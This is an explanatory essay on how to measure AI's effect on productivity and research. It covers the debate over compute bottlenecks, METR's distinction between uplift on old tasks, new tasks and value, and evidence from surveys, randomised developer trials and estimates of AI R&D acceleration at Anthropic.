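How much scarce computation limits research depends on whether people can make up for it with more thought, which might mean designing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They modelled research effort as a combination of computation and labour, using the same kind of formula that Demirer and colleagues applied to code and human effort. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between computation and labour. The table shows what happens to research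 effort if AI multiplies labour while computation stays the same, with the two inputs weighted equally.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 0.5 | × 1.8 | × 2 |
| 1 | × 3.2 | no limit |
| 2.58 | × 4.6 | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of the elasticity, 2.58 and −0.10, span almost the entire range of the table. The elasticity can't be negative in the model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

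The estimates conflict because they measure computation differently. From 2014 to 2024, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, which implies that it substitutes easily for labour. The second estimate counts how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet spending on experiments also rose relative to wages. Since the companies spent more even as the price rose, they probably had no good substitute for these experiments.

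Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly data on research computation, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computation, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments a company could run the same in every year, but the second version needs that number to vary. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

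Denain and Wu's later figures cast more doubt on the assumption that research spending outside the final runs is a third of the spending on them. At OpenAI in 2024, it was more than nine times the spending on final runs. At MiniMax it was only about 3.4 times, and because the ratio varies between companies, the error does not cancel out of the estimates.

Newer economic models have not answered this question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computation for experiments as a possible bottleneck, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves that bottleneck to future research. Yearly records of how each company divided its computation between experiments and final runs would help more than another model fitted to the same 27 observations.

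## How does the change in what people work on distort measured speedups?

When a tool speeds up some tasks more than others, people usually do more of the tasks it speeds up most. A speedup measured on this new mix of work tends to overstate the gain in what people achieve, while one measured on the old mix tends to understate it. The overstatement can be large enough to make a modest improvement look like a doubling.

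### Old tasks, new tasks and value

In a note from May 2026, METR defined three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how many times longer people's pre-AI work takes without AI than with it. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the work they choose once they have AI. Uplift in value is how many times more value they produce in the same period with AI than without it.

In METR's example, an engineer works eight hours a day, half on documents and half on pull requests, and each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then makes pull requests twice as fast. The engineer still splits the day equally and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. The old day's work would take six hours with AI, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or 1.33. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or 1.5. If the value of a day is the square root of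 the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to 5.66, an uplift of 1.41.

It is no accident that the value figure falls between the other two. Suppose people use their time as well as they can, and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. Call the uplift on old tasks O and the uplift on new tasks N. With AI, people could do O times as much of their old work in a day, so they would switch to a different mix only if it was worth at least that much. Uplift in value is therefore at least O. Without AI, they could have done 1/N of the new mix in a day, but they preferred the old one. The old day was therefore worth at least 1/N of the new day, and uplift in value is at most N:

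uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

Economists have long used the same argument to measure the cost of living, with money in place of METR's hours. After prices fall, a statistician can compare the old and new cost of the goods households used to buy (a Laspeyres index) or of the goods they buy now (a Paasche index). Households buy more of whatever became cheaper, so the old basket understates their gain and the new basket overstates it. The true index, which the economist Konüs described in 1924, measures how much less money they need to be equally well off.

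### How far apart the measures can be

Suppose people spend a share s of their time on tasks that a tool makes a times as fast, and e is the elasticity of substitution between those tasks and everything else they do. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives the formula

value uplift = [(1 − s) + s × a^(e−1)]^(1/(e−1)).

The table shows the formula's results for a tool that makes 10 percent of someone's work five times as fast. The formula is undefined at e = 1 but approaches a^s as e approaches 1.

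| Elasticity e | Time on fast tasks with AI | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1.087 | 1.087 | 1.087 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.087 | 1.12 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 10% | 1.087 | 1.17 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 36% | 1.087 | 1.40 | 2.43 |

With e = 2, the value uplift is 0.9 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.40. The fast tasks account for 0.5 of that 1.4, or about 36 percent, and take up the same share of the working day. A day's work from before AI now takes 0.9 + 0.1/5 = 0.92 days, an uplift of 1.087. A day's work with AI would have taken 0.643 + 0.357 × 5 = 2.43 days without it. One researcher could therefore report a 9 percent gain and another a 143 percent gain for the same person using the same tool, when the value of the person's work rose by 40 percent.

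Averaging the old-basket and new-basket indexes does not reliably fix this. Statisticians often take their geometric mean, which gives exactly the right answer for METR's engineer, 1.41, but gives 1.62 here, which is too high.

### What time shares reveal

The tool and the original workload are the same in every row of the table, but the time people spend on the fast tasks afterwards is different. Cunningham uses this difference to work backwards to the elasticity. If s′ is the new time share, then

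s′ / (1 − s′) = a^(e−1) × s / (1 − s).

When the share of time spent on the fast tasks rises from 10 to 36 percent, the ratio of time on fast tasks to time on other work rises fivefold, from 1/9 to 5/9. The tool is also five times as fast, so e − 1 must be 1 and e is 2. If people spend the same share of their time on the fast tasks as before, e is 1, and it is below 1 if they spend a smaller share because they are using the saved time on other work that limits them more.

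Both shares are necessary. Suppose someone now spends 10 percent of the day on tasks that AI makes five times as fast. If e is 0, those tasks used to take up 36 percent of the day, and the gain is 40 percent. If e is 2, they used to take up only 2 percent, and the gain is less than 9 percent. A company that starts recording how its staff spend their time only after adopting AI cannot tell these cases apart.

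### Cadillac tasks

The gap between speed and value is widest for what METR calls Cadillac tasks. People take these on only because AI has made them quick, and the tasks add much less value than the time savings suggest. Cunningham compares AI's effect to making a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota without making Toyotas any cheaper. People who would have bought a Toyota now get a better car, but they have not saved the difference between the old prices.

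Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began making personal apps with Claude Code once Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model could produce a working app in one attempt. Making them by hand might have taken months, so the time saving looks enormous. But the apps can't have been worth anything like months of his time, because he hadn't thought them worth the effort even after earlier AI tools made apps easier to make.

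In its survey of technical workers, METR imagines an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The uplift on that week's tasks is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9. But if the academic would have given up at most eight hours of ordinary work for the website, the week was worth at most 36 + 8 = 44 ordinary hours, and the uplift in value is at most 1.1.

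The constant-elasticity formula fails for tasks that people spent no time on before AI. For these tasks s is zero, so the formula gives no gain however fast they become. Cunningham gives the example of an invention that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99 percent. People who spent almost nothing on gold before seem to gain almost nothing. But if they then spend 1 percent of their income on gold, they seem to be twice as rich, because everything they now buy would have cost about twice their income at the old prices. The true gain depends on how much gold they would buy at each price in between. For AI, Cunningham suggests adding artificial delays to tasks, such as five minutes of CAPTCHA puzzles, to see which ones people stop doing.

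Cadillac tasks can also fall within a category of work that people already did. Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic estimated that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by about 17 percent, by combining an 80 percent time saving on the tasks people bring to it with the 11 percent of paid work that falls into the same categories. METR objects that people may bring Claude tasks they would not otherwise have done. Someone might use it to translate a paragraph five times as fast without becoming five times as fast at the translations they did before. If people switch to such tasks within a category, a huge measured speedup can come with almost no gain in value.

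Epoch AI asked AI models to estimate how long each change to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken an engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, a contributor's work for the day came to more than 24 estimated hours on 8 percent of active days among the 41 main contributors, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Nobody could do that much work in a day by hand, which suggests that AI helped. But Epoch AI treats the estimates as only an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

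Some additional work is more valuable. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27 percent of their work with Claude would not have been done without it, and some of that work may have been experiments that turned out to matter. But the time it would have taken by hand is a poor measure of its value.

### From eight times the code to research output

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the same formula to estimate the effect on research. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI does not help with the other half.

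| Elasticity e | Coding speedup per hour | Time spent coding with AI | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 23 | 17% | × 2.75 |
| 1 | × 8 | 50% | × 2.83 |
| 2 | × 4.8 | 83% | × 2.91 |

The uplift hardly depends on the elasticity e, although the speedup per hour does. If e is low, people shift time away from coding, so code could grow eightfold only if coding became extremely fast, which leaves a lot of time for other research. If e is high, people move most of their time into coding, so a smaller speedup produces the same growth. The uplifts at different elasticities are so similar partly by coincidence, since they agree most closely when output grows by a factor of about 7.4.

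The eightfold figure may overstate how much Anthropic's code grew, because AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers' completed tasks had between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many added lines when they could use AI. If the factor is 1.83, which Kwa uses as a rough central estimate, Anthropic's code grew about 4.4-fold after adjusting for the extra lines. Kwa also allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, and with both adjustments estimates a research uplift of between 1.84 and 2.08.

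Some of the code may also do very little for research. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of every dependency between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. His colleague Nate Rush thinks these problems are more serious than Kwa does. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as necessary and half of the rest has very little value, useful code grew only about 2.7-fold. The simplest version of the formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. He points out that AI probably helps with other parts of research too, which would raise the figure.

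Anthropic could settle much of this disagreement by measuring how its researchers' time has shifted and how much of the new code they use.

### Speed and value in METR's survey

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said AI made their tasks three times as fast. METR also asked about value in three ways, including how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

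Respondents reported a larger increase in speed than in value, as the framework predicts for people who measure their speed on new tasks. METR had expected a bigger gap because it thought many respondents would have moved into very different work, like the academic with the website.

The numbers are less trustworthy than the direction of the gap. METR recruited respondents through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's own contacts, and only about 2 percent of the people it emailed took part. METR designed two of the value questions to give equivalent answers, but the answers differed. Seven people gave at least two value estimates of tenfold or more. METR was able to look at public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

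Respondents recalled an uplift in value of 1.3 for March 2025 and expected 2.5 for March 2027. The recalled figure is close to what developers believed during METR's early-2025 trial. They thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made their tasks take 19 percent longer.

### A trial that lost some of its tasks

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a follow-up to that trial with 57 experienced open-source developers, ten of whom had taken part the first time. Developers described each task they planned to do, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. The study covered more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

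METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier.

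For example, suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours by hand and 4.5 with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All ten would take 80 hours by hand and 40 with AI, so AI halves the time. If the developer submits only the first eight to a trial, the trial finds a saving of 10 percent.

Whether 10 percent is wrong depends on what the trial is meant to measure. If the developer used to do these 20-hour tasks by hand but is no longer willing to, the trial understates even the uplift on old tasks. If the developer would never have done them by hand, they are new tasks, and leaving them out brings the result closer to the uplift on old tasks. The real trial probably lost tasks of both kinds, so its results do not cleanly measure either form of uplift.

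The blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some evidence that selection mattered. It estimated a speedup of 6 percent across the whole sample, but 12 percent for tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. If developers can partly tell which tasks AI will help with most, and withhold those tasks, the trial will understate the benefit.

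Some developers told METR that even on the tasks they submitted, the code quality, or the number of tests and amount of documentation, differed depending on whether they could use AI. If they used AI to write more tests, the time comparison missed that part of the gain. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and struggled to say how long each task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR still thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but regards the trial as very weak evidence of how much more.

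### When the ordering fails

The rule that value lies between the two speedups depends on people knowing how much AI helps with each task. For example, AI might halve the time a developer needs to write tests but make fixing bugs take 20 percent longer. An old day with four hours of each would now take 6.8 hours, an uplift of 1.18. If the developer wrongly believes that AI helps most with bugs and now spends seven hours fixing them and one hour writing tests, the same work would have taken 7.8 hours without AI. Uplift on the new tasks is 0.98, lower than on the old ones. Cunningham and Whitfill's proof excludes this case by assuming that AI never makes a task slower, but METR's first trial suggests that it can.

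People may also have good reasons not to maximise today's output. METR notes that someone might spend extra time with an AI tool to learn it, and Kwa adds that coding with agents can be fun. In either case, the time people spend on a task no longer shows how much its output is worth, which also makes estimates of the elasticity from time shares less reliable.

The proof also assumes that twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, which is often untrue in research. If a lab can run every experiment in half the time, the uplift is exactly 2 with either the old mix or the new one. But if the lab learns less from the second hundred experiments than from the first hundred, it learns less than twice as much overall. Cunningham and Whitfill offer another definition of value uplift, based on how much longer it would take to achieve the same value without AI. This definition also gives 2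 in the example, but in general the answer can depend on whether one starts from the old level of value or the new one.

### Speedups and fixed research goals

A large speedup on new work may do little to help a research team reach an existing goal sooner. Suppose a project needs 90 days of slow work, such as choosing questions and interpreting results, and 10 days of coding, which AI makes five times as fast. If the team keeps to its plan, it finishes in 92 days. If e is 2 and the team lets coding grow to 36 percent of its time, each day's work becomes 40 percent more valuable, but only 64 percent of each day goes to the slow work. The original project then takes 140 days, compared with 100 without AI, even though the team has made good use of its time by its own standards.

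This holds only if the extra coding can't replace any of the slow work the project needs. For example, a better simulation might make a month of measurements unnecessary, and the project would then reach its goal sooner.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the company gave 400 social scientists two months of free access to Claude Code. After six months they had started 14 percent more empirical projects than a control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers. They were also more likely to use AI for robustness checks (39 percent, against 28 percent in the control group), which test whether a result holds under different choices in the analysis. The extra projects could still become papers, since six months is short for social science. Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern among developers, whose gains were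 smaller in releases than in code.

Scientists in other fields report something similar. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of this time back into research. The scientists also described a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, because AI speeds up computational work more than physical experiments.

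A study can prevent people from withholding tasks or swapping them for easier ones by giving everyone the same task. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. But the pilot didn't measure the speedup over working without AI, and it covered only one kind of research.

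A fixed task also leaves out the work people would have chosen to do instead. If Fable 5 made a new kind of experiment worthwhile, this pilot could not detect it. A fixed-goal measure would not count the additional projects in Anthropic's trial, even if one of them led to an important finding.

Another approach ignores tasks and measures the pace of results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's main estimate as roughly twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks. The factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders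 cannot easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Dashboards and unnecessary code can't inflate a measure like this, since they don't make a model better. But it doesn't measure how much more each researcher achieves, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the pace of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. If that is right, researchers with the same chips would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace.
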